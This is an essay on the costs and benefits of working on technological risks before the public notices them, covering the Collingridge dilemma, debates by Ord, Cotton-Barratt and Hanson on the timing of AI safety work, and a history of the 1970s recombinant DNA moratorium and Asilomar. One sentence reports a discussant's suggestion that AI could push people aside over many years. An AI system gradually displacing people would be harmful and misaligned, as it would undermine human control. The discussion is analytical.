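# Working on a technological risk before the public notices it: costs and benefits

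## What it means to work on a risk before the public notices it

Specialists sometimes study the dangers of a technology for years before newspapers, voters and legislatures take an interest. Here, *obscurity* means that period, whether or not anyone wants to avoid attention. It ends with *wide attention*, meaning sustained coverage in general news together with action by elected politicians. Obscurity may help a small group talk frankly and agree on rules quickly. It can also do harm, because the group decides matters in which other people would have wanted a say, and may later find that few of them trust it.

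People who work in obscurity on a technological risk have authority over the technology in some fields but not in others. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., 1974) urged scientists everywhere to put off two types of gene-splicing experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. Its eleven signatories were leaders of the young field, and two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had done some of its founding experiments. From about 2000, by contrast, people who feared that humans might lose control of advanced AI did much of their arguing on mailing lists and blogs. Few of them ran an AI laboratory, and they had no experiments of their own to call off.

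Four other fields have had some period of obscurity. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. Gain-of-function research gives viruses new abilities, such as spreading between mammals. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with aerosols in the upper atmosphere. Mirror life would consist of organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in existing life.

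### Four stages of attention

A risk can have the attention of a few individuals, a profession, political and business elites, or the general public. Recombinant DNA, the gene-splicing technique of 1974, drew the attention of all four in about six years. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Paul Berg at Stanford and urged him not to put genes from a tumour virus into a gut bacterium, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. By 1973 scientists at a professional conference were asking the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem. The first newspaper story appeared in 1974, as its reporter later recalled in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*. In June 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, questioned scientists at public hearings, recorded in the MIT film *Hypothetical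 Risk* (1978). National politicians were the last to get involved, and by May 1977 there were three bills before a Senate committee and four before a House subcommittee, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate DNA Bill Draws Vellucci Ire*.

The dates below mark roughly when each risk first reached each audience.

| Case | A few individuals | A profession | Political and business elites | General public |
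|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | 1973–74 | 1976–77 | 1974–76 |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Mid-1980s | By the early 2000s, mostly to reject it | Early 2000s, when US funding went to other work | 1986, through a popular book |
| Gain-of-function research | 2001 | 2011–12 | 2014, with a US funding moratorium | 2020 onwards |
| Solar geoengineering | 1965, among advisers to the US president | 2006 | 2009–10, with the first legislative hearings | Still partial |
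| Mirror life | Before December 2024, in private | December 2024 | 2026, just beginning | December 2024 onwards, in scattered coverage |
| AI safety | About 2000 | Mid-2010s | 2023, with some executives earlier | 2023 |

Mirror life is the least advanced of the six. The December 2024 warning had 38 authors in nine countries and was backed by a 300-page technical report, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from mirror bacteria*. Some general newspapers reported it immediately, but the subject was still unfamiliar enough in July 2026 that *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explained it to magazine readers from scratch. It is similarly unfamiliar to policymakers, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) addresses officials who "might encounter this new topic" in a briefing. AI safety, meaning research and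 advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, took much longer to get from the first column to the second. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy still regarded research on AI risk as "nascent" in mid-2016, as Luke Muehlhauser notes in its *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*.

Molecular nanotechnology is the exception. Its advocates reached the public almost immediately but never persuaded the relevant profession, so a single scale from "obscure" to "famous" would misplace it.

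### Obscurity, secrecy and neglect by experts

Secrecy is the deliberate withholding of information. A risk can be obscure without it, simply because most people are paying attention to other things. Time's *Doomsday* compares the 1974 appeal with an episode in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany could not use it. Both were acts of self-restraint, but the physicists wanted to keep information from spreading, while the biologists published their appeal in both *Science* and *Nature*, where anyone with access to a library could read it.

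Secrecy and public inattention can overlap, as they did while the mirror-life group prepared its warning in private, but they cause different problems. Secrecy stops outsiders from checking a claim even when they want to, and it can hide conduct that a norm forbids. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what others would condemn.

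A risk can be obscure to the public without being neglected by experts. For decades, some scientists cared a great deal about climate change while legislatures paid it little attention. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that by the time climate change reached the policy agenda, researchers had known the basic mechanism for more than a century and had confirmed two to three decades earlier that the effect could be large.

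Advocates of molecular nanotechnology wrote for a broad audience before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of mainstream chemistry. Chemists responded with *boundary work*, in which established scientists try to mark certain people or claims as outside science. Open Philanthropy's review describes this as a plausible but uncertain reason for the field's slow growth, since doubts about whether the proposed machines could work at all might fully explain it.

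Experts can also neglect a question that is part of their own job, but the subject doesn't always stay marginal, because outsiders may take it up. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. Philosophers and theologians took up the subject instead, and when government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, these outsiders were the people who had studied it.

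### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the case for working early on a risk goes back to David Collingridge, a British scholar who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his argument from the book that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

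A new technology's effects are hard to predict early because they depend on what people build with it, how widely they use it and how they rearrange their lives around it, and none of that has happened yet. By the time the effects are visible, the technology is harder to change because firms have invested in plants, users have formed habits, and a constituency wants the technology to continue. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment. It raises what he called the *control cost*, which is the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken.

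Energy planning was one of his examples. To be safe, planners forecast high growth in demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use it, so the forecast looks correct. Investing in efficiency or smaller plants then seems riskier, although nobody has tried it.

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct rather than trying to predict better. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs when the control cost is unknown, and favouring technologies whose failures show up soon and do little damage. He also distrusted experts as overseers, because he thought they tend to be optimistic and to favour the needs of the large organisations that commission them. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but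 leave out this part of his work. They also object that he wanted affected people to have influence over technology but never explained how to identify them in advance or how to give them power against stronger interests.

The dilemma is also less absolute than its usual wording suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of experience and finds that new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Risks from scientific research, such as recombinant DNA and gain-of-function work, are harder to foresee but easier to control, because public agencies fund much of the research and the researchers tend to know one another. The article places AI, nanotechnology and climate engineering in a much less favourable group, where each name covers so many activities that the risks are hard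 both to foresee and to control.

The period before the public notices a risk often coincides with the first half of the dilemma, when the technology is easy to steer. *Mirror Life*, a Think Global Health article by two people who co-wrote the mirror-life warning, notes that the warning appeared at least a decade before anyone could build such an organism. But climate change was still obscure when fossil fuels were already about as entrenched as a technology can be. Early action is easy because the technology is young. The public's inattention may also help or hinder it, but that effect is more difficult to establish.

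### Four claims, and what would count against them

The first claim is that obscurity helps a community set *norms*, shared rules of conduct that members expect one another to follow, whether or not the law requires it. Good evidence would be a norm that specialists adopted before the risk drew wide attention and kept even when following it was against their interests. Berg and colleagues conceded that their request would mean postponing, and possibly abandoning, worthwhile experiments, which is the kind of sacrifice to look for. The claim is doubtful if norms appear only once legislators threaten to write them, or if only people with nothing to lose follow them.

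A strong norm can still be mistaken or easily broken, so adoption isn't a sufficient test. Korzekwa describes a taboo on geoengineering research that broke down around 2006, when the atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen published on the subject. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. While opposition to experiments lasted, opponents could cite a lack of safety evidence that their own opposition had prevented anyone from gathering.

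Pollack's phone call to Berg is a clear example of *informal monitoring*, in which members of a field learn what others are doing and object through personal contact, without an inspector. The second claim is that small, little-known communities do this well. More calls of that kind, made before the experiment and followed by a change of plan, would support the claim. Cases in which colleagues first heard of a dangerous experiment from a journal or a leak would count against it. The claim is hard to test because a field that monitors its members perfectly can have the same clean record as one that doesn't look. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium, a temporary halt that depended on voluntary compliance. That may well be right, but Berg and Singer helped to organise the conference that followed the moratorium, and there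 were no inspectors to check compliance.

A group has a *credibility deficit* when people outside it are ready to discount its warnings because of who its members are, how they are funded or how they behaved earlier. The third claim is that years of obscurity leave a group with such a deficit when attention arrives. Evidence for this would be an audience that dismisses an argument from the early group but accepts the same argument from somebody else. If the audience rejects it from everyone, the argument itself may be weak. The history of medical ethics is evidence against the claim, since the quiet years there gave outsiders a body of work that brought them authority. Success might also lead to a deficit. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that scientific self-regulation in the style of the 1970s won public acquiescence for a while but bred distrust in the long run.

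The fourth claim concerns *path dependence*, the tendency of early choices to become hard to reverse, so that later outcomes depend on the order of events. A small group makes those early choices with few critics present. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. An early choice supports the claim only if it outlasted the reasons for it and a workable alternative existed at the time, since some early choices last because they are correct. Early choices that proved easy to revise count against the claim. For example, Berg and Singer report that officials relaxed the original strict guidelines for recombinant DNA as knowledge accumulated, until most such experiments needed no regulation.

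### Rival explanations

Obscure fields are usually small, so the effects of small size are easily mistaken for effects of obscurity. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the calm of some debates about research hazards to small, tightly connected networks of sophisticated researchers, and does not cite public inattention as a cause. Studying a small field under heavy publicity, or a large field unknown to outsiders, would help to separate the two effects.

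Colleagues and governments can keep track of work that needs rare, costly or conspicuous equipment, even without press coverage. Korzekwa contrasts a nuclear power plant, which observers can recognise early in construction, with a data centre, where training an AI model may be hard to tell from updating a search engine. Funders can also influence research. The US National Institutes of Health paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, so some researchers who seemed to be following a norm may have been deferring to their funder.

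Restraint is also easier when nobody expects to make a fortune. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes commercial ambition as already in tension with safety concerns in early gene cloning, but the flow of products grew only from the mid-1980s. Korzekwa puts the possible benefits of solar geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, against costs of $1 billion to $10 billion, but those gains would be hard for any particular party to collect. That uncertainty about who could capture the gains is Korzekwa's main reason for doubting that such cases show real resistance to temptation. AI developers, by contrast, plainly expect to profit.

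It also matters whether the feared harm was real. After twenty years and millions of recombinant DNA experiments, Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health. That is reassuring about the technology, but it makes the rules hard to evaluate, because useless precautions would have had the same result. *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open the possibility that the risk assessments in such episodes were closer to ritual than to knowledge, and that everybody was lucky. Whether the risk is real also affects the credibility of those who dismiss it. If atom-by-atom assemblers are impossible, the chemists who dismissed them were exercising judgement rather than prejudice.

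Selection may be the worst of these problems. People study the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on terms for resuming their work, because it became a legend. Hurlbut calls it "near-mythic". Korzekwa's project deliberately chose technologies that somebody had held back from using. A risk that a dozen people discussed in a newsletter and everyone then forgot leaves historians almost nothing to find. Famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how much early groups matter, for good or ill. Counting cases also can't isolate the effect of obscurity, because there are only six, with at least five confounds among them. The analysis has to rely more on evidence from within each case: who objected to whom, what a researcher gave up, and what reason that researcher gave at the time.

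## The case for starting early and the case for waiting

The Collingridge dilemma concerns when to control a technology. Someone who worries about a risk that few others have noticed faces the more practical question of what to do this year and what to leave for later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the answer depends on the kind of work. He was writing about existential risk, the threat of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects, but most of his reasoning also applies to smaller dangers.

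### Ord's five factors

*Nearsightedness* is a reason to delay research on specific remedies. Distant threats are hard to make out, so work on them is often misdirected. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have done more good than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that remedies for future problems may turn out to be "infeasible, disproportionate, or unnecessary". The company defers work on some risks until it has more evidence.

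The other four factors favour starting early. *Course setting* means working out what a group ought to be doing and getting it to change direction. This is best done early because a mistake does more harm the longer it continues. A movement might, for example, spend years training specialists in one risk when it needed generalists. *Self-improvement* covers education, better organisation, political influence and anything else that permanently increases what people can do. People who gain these things early have longer to use them.

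*Growth* means using labour now to obtain more labour later, which is a reason to raise funds and recruit earlier. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much work after two or three decades, and recruitment can increase the available labour much faster than that for a while. Ord thinks an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

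*Serial depth* matters when steps have to follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do. If avoiding a risk takes a long series of discoveries, some of the research has to begin early, because hiring many researchers at the end won't shorten the series. Ord was least sure of this factor. The business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. These guesses depended on the danger being far off, and a survey of AI experts had just given a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. He allowed for some early research, but only because it might show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect or give a movement a focus.

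In the online discussion of *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, one reader objected that a group which only talks about doing research attracts people who like to talk about research, and added that the movement might disband before it got to the research. That seems a serious problem for a plan to recruit first and investigate later, since the plan works only if the movement survives and keeps its purpose.

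### Cotton-Barratt's case for early research

Ord's advice becomes less convincing if the danger might come soon. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) combines this uncertainty about timing with the assumptions that extra work brings diminishing returns and that more people will work on the problem in future. Each person already working on the problem makes a bigger difference if the risk arrives early, because nobody else will be there to help, than if it arrives late, after a large field has had time to prepare.

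The diminishing returns come from uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Suppose solving it could take anywhere from ten to ten thousand person-years, with each order of magnitude about equally likely. Going from 100 person-years to 1,000 then has the same chance of solving it as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, so the gain from one more person-year is inversely proportional to the work already done.

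Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI arriving within 20 years, compared with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. He calculated the relative value of work on the early scenario by multiplying three ratios, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated for him. Their median answers were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that present work on it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and that the late scenario would receive ten times the resources. Together these make work on the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable. But the answers varied widely. Multiplying the lowest answers gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt himself called the models crude.

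That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do. His second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that work leads to more work, so that adding 1% to all the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The eventual size of the field then no longer affects the comparison, and work on the late scenario is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt concluded that work on the late scenario is useful mainly for attracting more people, which is close to what Ord had said.

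### A worked example

A simplified case shows where the advantage of early work comes from. Let the value of *W* person-years of total work be the natural logarithm of *W*, so that one more person-year adds about 1/*W*. There is a 10% chance that the risk arrives early, after 100 person-years of work, and a 90% chance that it arrives late, after 10,000. A person-year of research done now counts in both cases:

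0.1/100 + 0.9/10,000 = 0.00109

A person-year done later counts only if the risk arrives late, so it is worth 0.9/10,000 = 0.00009, about a twelfth as much.

Most of that gap depends on the field growing. If the field reached only 100 person-years in the late case too, a person-year would be worth almost as much later (0.009) as now (0.01). In this model, early research is valuable because the risk is obscure now and probably won't stay that way.

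Nearsightedness about which work will matter can cancel the advantage of starting early. If only a tenth of early work is relevant, a person-year now is worth 0.000109, nearly the same as a later one. A harsher discount would favour waiting. But Ord's discount was for dangers decades away, and people can see a nearby danger better. If the discount applies only to the late case, early work is still about eleven times as valuable.

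Recruitment can be worth more than both. If Ord is right that a year of recruiting yields a hundred later person-years, that year is worth about 100 × 0.00009 = 0.009, or eight times as much as a year of research now, though it achieves nothing if the risk arrives early. This assumes that the recruits wouldn't have come anyway. If publicity would eventually have produced ninety of those person-years, the year of recruiting is worth only 0.0009, slightly less than the year of research.

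### Waiting until the problem is visible

The economist Robin Hanson has repeatedly argued for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he asked listeners to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war. They would have known nothing useful about it, and he thinks the time to build a field is just before somebody needs it. He added in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that detailed knowledge of concrete systems has usually been key to controlling them, and that money invested now will pay for more analysis later.

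Hanson accepted that early work makes sense if a dangerous AI could appear suddenly, but he thought this unlikely because most innovation comes in small steps. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. But by March 2026, as Ord notes in *Broad Timelines*, many staunch believers in slow progress expected it within 10 or 20 years. Anyone who plans to build a field just in time needs to know roughly when it will be needed, and Hanson's estimate would have delayed the start for decades.

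People also disagree about whether money spent late can make up for lost time. In the discussion of *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post by the AI safety writer Wei Dai, Hanson argued that solving problems depends mostly on total resources. One participant replied that fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have done Einstein's work, and that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Another thought that extra teams do help when a single breakthrough is enough, since each has its own chance of finding it. Wei Dai believed that the safest approaches to AI depended on hard philosophical problems, and that it would be hopeless to wait for a clear ten-year warning before starting on them. Hanson doubted that philosophy would be much use once engineers could examine real systems, but he still wanted a few people to keep watch in the meantime.

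Later models mostly favour spending sooner. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, when they were spending at most 3%. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a company that can pause AI development for a year to do safety research. Pausing later is better only if the extra protection it brings outweighs both the protection lost in the meantime and any added danger during the pause. In Gan's main scenario, a pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later date does better. That scenario assumes that safety research is as productive on weak models as on strong ones, and that its findings still apply as models improve. A believer in nearsightedness would dispute these assumptions,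 and relaxing either one strengthens the case for waiting. The risk figures come from forecasters' judgements.

### When early work adds to the danger

Ord's and Cotton-Barratt's analyses largely take public attention as given. Cotton-Barratt's second model lets early work attract more work, but only on safety. Warnings about a powerful technology can also interest rivals and investors in building it, and some people who worried about AI went on to found AI companies.

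Even a small effect of this kind matters in the worked example. The late case is better than the early one by ln(10,000) − ln(100), or about 4.6. A year of research now gains 0.00109, so it does net harm if it raises the chance of early arrival by more than 0.00109/4.6, or about one in 4,200. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so a researcher could do harm without being able to tell.

Accurate information can cause harm even when nobody misunderstands it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) used that term for the risks of spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or only an idea. Knowing that a fission bomb is possible, for example, could be all the guidance a capable physicist needs.

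An *attention hazard* can arise even if every relevant fact is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. If experts concentrate on defending against viruses, they may signal that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The better the experts are at identifying the worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

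Obscurity therefore offers some protection, but that doesn't mean researchers should hide their work. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, as when Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban the rather dull memoir *Spycatcher* made it a bestseller. He also thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it didn't exist, because ignorance has dangers of its own. His paper catalogues the hazards but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are. A small group can use it to work out what to check before publishing, but not to decide whether to publish.

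Bostrom describes another hazard for a field in its early years. Some topics attract cranks, and able researchers may avoid those topics for fear of looking unserious. It is then sensible for each researcher to wait until the field becomes respectable, but if they all wait, it may stay disreputable.

### Waiting for the public to notice

People who wait until a risk has wide attention can expect more money and more colleagues, but they will also have less time and face opponents who have already taken positions. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world probably won't be resolved until the transformation is happening, when it will be too late for all but "the most knee-jerk responses". A gradual change doesn't guarantee a chance to act either. One participant in the discussion with Hanson suggested that AI could push people aside over many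 years, in plain view, while the economic incentives to keep using it grew too strong to resist.

Engineering offers some support for starting early. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of early internet protocols, whose designers mostly didn't plan for security and left later users with large continuing costs. It also cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. This is a reason to involve safety researchers early, provided they know enough by then to give good advice.

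However, Hanson, Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that early warnings can weaken later ones. Hanson feared that years of public worry about AI would teach people to dismiss it as scaremongering before the problem became acute. Cotton-Barratt observed that a warning about a risk with a 1% chance of arriving soon will look foolish in hindsight 99 times out of 100. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration. Public forecasts create this danger much more than research does, so it is more a reason to prepare quietly than to delay the work.

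Ord's advice has shifted since 2014. His median date for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong is now 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years. He recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for an early arrival, and he accepts that direct work on AI safety is worth more now because fewer people are doing it than will be later. But he suspects that specialists already concentrate too much on the next few years. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, but he sees only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so writing the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave the same median and said he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

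Readers of *Broad Timelines* disagreed with him for different reasons. One put a 25% chance on AI fully automating its own research within two and a half years, and argued that most people should plan for that. This reader thought work aimed at the near future would still be fairly useful if AI took longer, while work aimed at the distant future would help less if AI came soon. Another denied that specialists were preparing well for an early arrival, because they put too much effort into making AI safe and too little into delaying it. The worked example partly supports this complaint, because in it a year of work that lowered the chance of early arrival by one in 4,200 would be worth as much as a year of safety research.

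## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982: scientists write their own rules

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms in one molecule. Biologists usually make it with restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut in the same way. A researcher can use EcoRI to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that many bacteria carry, and insert a foreign gene into the gap. Once the plasmid is back inside a bacterium, it multiplies along with the foreign gene.

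The experiments usually used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists worried that a strain with genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory, settle in people's intestines and give them cancer. They also worried that other strains might make botulinum toxin or resist antibiotics. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, records stranger fears, such as one biologist's suggestion that *E. coli* able to digest cellulose might use up the roughage in people's diets and cause bowel disease.

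Laboratory habits made an escape more likely. Many molecular biologists had trained in other fields and knew little about handling germs. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes them drawing cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to keep the liquid out of their mouths. Paul Berg remembered that experienced microbiologists were horrified to see students pour gallons of bacteria down the drain.

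### Pollack's objection

In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to join bacterial DNA to genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the result into *E. coli*. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the laboratory, described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor. Her instructor there, Robert Pollack, then phoned Berg.

Berg was annoyed and argued back, but most of the colleagues he consulted opposed the experiment. David Baltimore of MIT recalled advising him not to do it, because the chance of harm was small but nobody could argue that it was zero. That autumn Berg postponed the step involving *E. coli* and asked Pollack to help him organise a conference on tumour viruses. Mertz decided that she did not want to be responsible for even a one in 10³⁰ chance of disaster, although by 1972 she was working on gene splicing again.

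Pollack later admitted that he was free to worry because his own research didn't need the technique. If it had, he thought he would probably have found a reason not to worry: "a shade comes over your eyes when the problems affect your own work."

Two months after the workshop, informal pressure at Cold Spring Harbor worked against precautions. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had found hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory infections, and was reluctant to share them with laboratories that wouldn't agree to precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the director of Cold Spring Harbor, confronted him over coffee and threatened to complain to the NIH director and to Congress. Lewis sent the samples the next month. The NIH later required recipients of such viruses to sign an agreement about precautions, but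 Fredrickson notes that a number of them failed to keep it. Personal contact was a good way to find out what colleagues were doing, but it didn't reliably make them more careful.

### From the first Asilomar meeting to the moratorium

The meeting Berg wanted took place in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 100 scientists attended, nearly all American, and the organisers made no effort to invite the press. The participants found no evidence that any known virus caused human cancer. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates.

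Scientists disagreed about how much risk was tolerable. A Yale scientist said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for progress against cancer. Watson objected that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. The published proceedings didn't mention recombinant DNA, and Lewis came away less worried about laboratory viruses.

That June, at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had used EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Somebody called out that scientists could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The conference had only half a day left, and the discussion took about half an hour. Attendees voted overwhelmingly to send a letter asking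 the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. A smaller majority voted to publish the letter in *Science*, where it appeared in September.

The letter didn't create a norm by itself. Later in 1973 Cohen and Boyer drafted a paper on putting frog DNA into bacteria, with one sentence advising colleagues to consider the possible biohazards carefully. A reviewer called the sentence ridiculous, and they removed it. Berg kept getting calls from scientists who wanted materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). He asked whether they had thought about the dangers and found that they hadn't.

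The Academy asked Berg to assemble a committee, and he met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974. Berg recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. In an appeal published that July, the committee asked scientists to put off making plasmids that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. It also asked them not to join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. It asked them only to think carefully before putting animal genes into bacteria.

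Baltimore later explained that the weaker wording was tactical. The dangers of the first two types were obvious enough for colleagues to accept a halt without much thought, but stronger wording on the third might have reduced support for the whole statement. Because the committee chose a moratorium that scientists were likely to observe, their compliance is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it might seem.

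Even so, some scientists gave up work they wanted to do. Baltimore set aside polio studies that used the technique. Roy Curtiss, the biologist who had worried about roughage, stopped experiments already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum calling for tighter restrictions.

### The February 1975 conference

Participants at the second Asilomar meeting had to decide whether to end the moratorium and on what terms. Berg chose about 150 scientists from 16 countries to attend. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

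Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of gene splicing in weapons. The organisers felt that they had no control over germ warfare and no special competence in ethics, and they thought the immediate hazards would take up all their time. One of the conference's working groups disagreed about weapons. It wrote that military uses were perhaps the greatest danger of altered microbes and called for a treaty to ban such uses. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, a general ban agreed between states, came into force a month after the conference. The ban didn't prevent such work, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons researchers had used recombinant DNA techniques. A conference of biologists probably couldn't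 have prevented that either, but the organisers had left out a danger that turned out to be real.

The participants spent most of their time on technical details. The working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, and Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The group on animal viruses thought that existing guidelines for tumour viruses were mostly adequate. Only Lewis dissented, arguing that nobody should begin such experiments until researchers had developed safer carriers for the DNA. The next day the group produced a unanimous report that was somewhat closer to his position.

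Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, offered a way out of the deadlock by promoting *biological containment*, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This would back up *physical containment*, such as special rooms and equipment. Some participants stayed up that night to design a safer virus for carrying genes.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that society should weigh the benefits of their work against its risks, and that they weren't competent to do so alone. Roger Dworkin explained who might sue them after an accident, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might have authority over their laboratories. He recalled that ideas lawyers would have found elementary struck the scientists as "novel, shocking and frightening". Berg thought the session changed the outcome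 of the meeting. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who was there, was disappointed that his colleagues seemed more worried about lawsuits than about giving people cancer.

The organisers spent the night writing a statement. It sorted experiments into four tiers, from fairly harmless ones, such as putting frog genes into bacteria, to dangerous ones, such as putting cancer genes into a human virus. Each tier had its own level of containment, and scientists were to defer a few experiments. The organisers had wanted to avoid a vote because they expected to lose, but Brenner pressed for one. Only four or five people opposed the statement, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

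The size of that majority is hard to interpret because the scientists were under pressure to agree. Baltimore had warned at the start that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Cohen protested that he was voting on a text without having seen its final wording, and he said later that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak. The organisers edited the text after the vote. They also refused to publish the plasmid group's full report, in case it looked like a minority opinion. The pressure to agree probably helped the scientists finish in four days.

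The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Writing permanent rules took sixteen months. The committee revised its July 1975 draft after 48 biologists condemned it as substantially weaker than the safety standards their colleagues thought necessary. The final guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and added requirements for weakened organisms. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) finds that the European Molecular Biology Organization also had a key role in guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

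### Cambridge and Congress

On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first hearing on gene splicing. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at P3, the second-highest level of containment. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces how the city found out. Harvard had advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classifieds, describing plans to "renovate" some space without explicitly mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe the university's internal review. A local paper ran a cover story, and a secretary passed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

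Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He talked about Frankenstein, but he also asked why a risky laboratory should be in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and what would happen to bacteria that went down the drain. The scientists at Asilomar had treated safety as a matter for researchers and their funders, but Vellucci saw it as a public health issue, over which the city had legal power.

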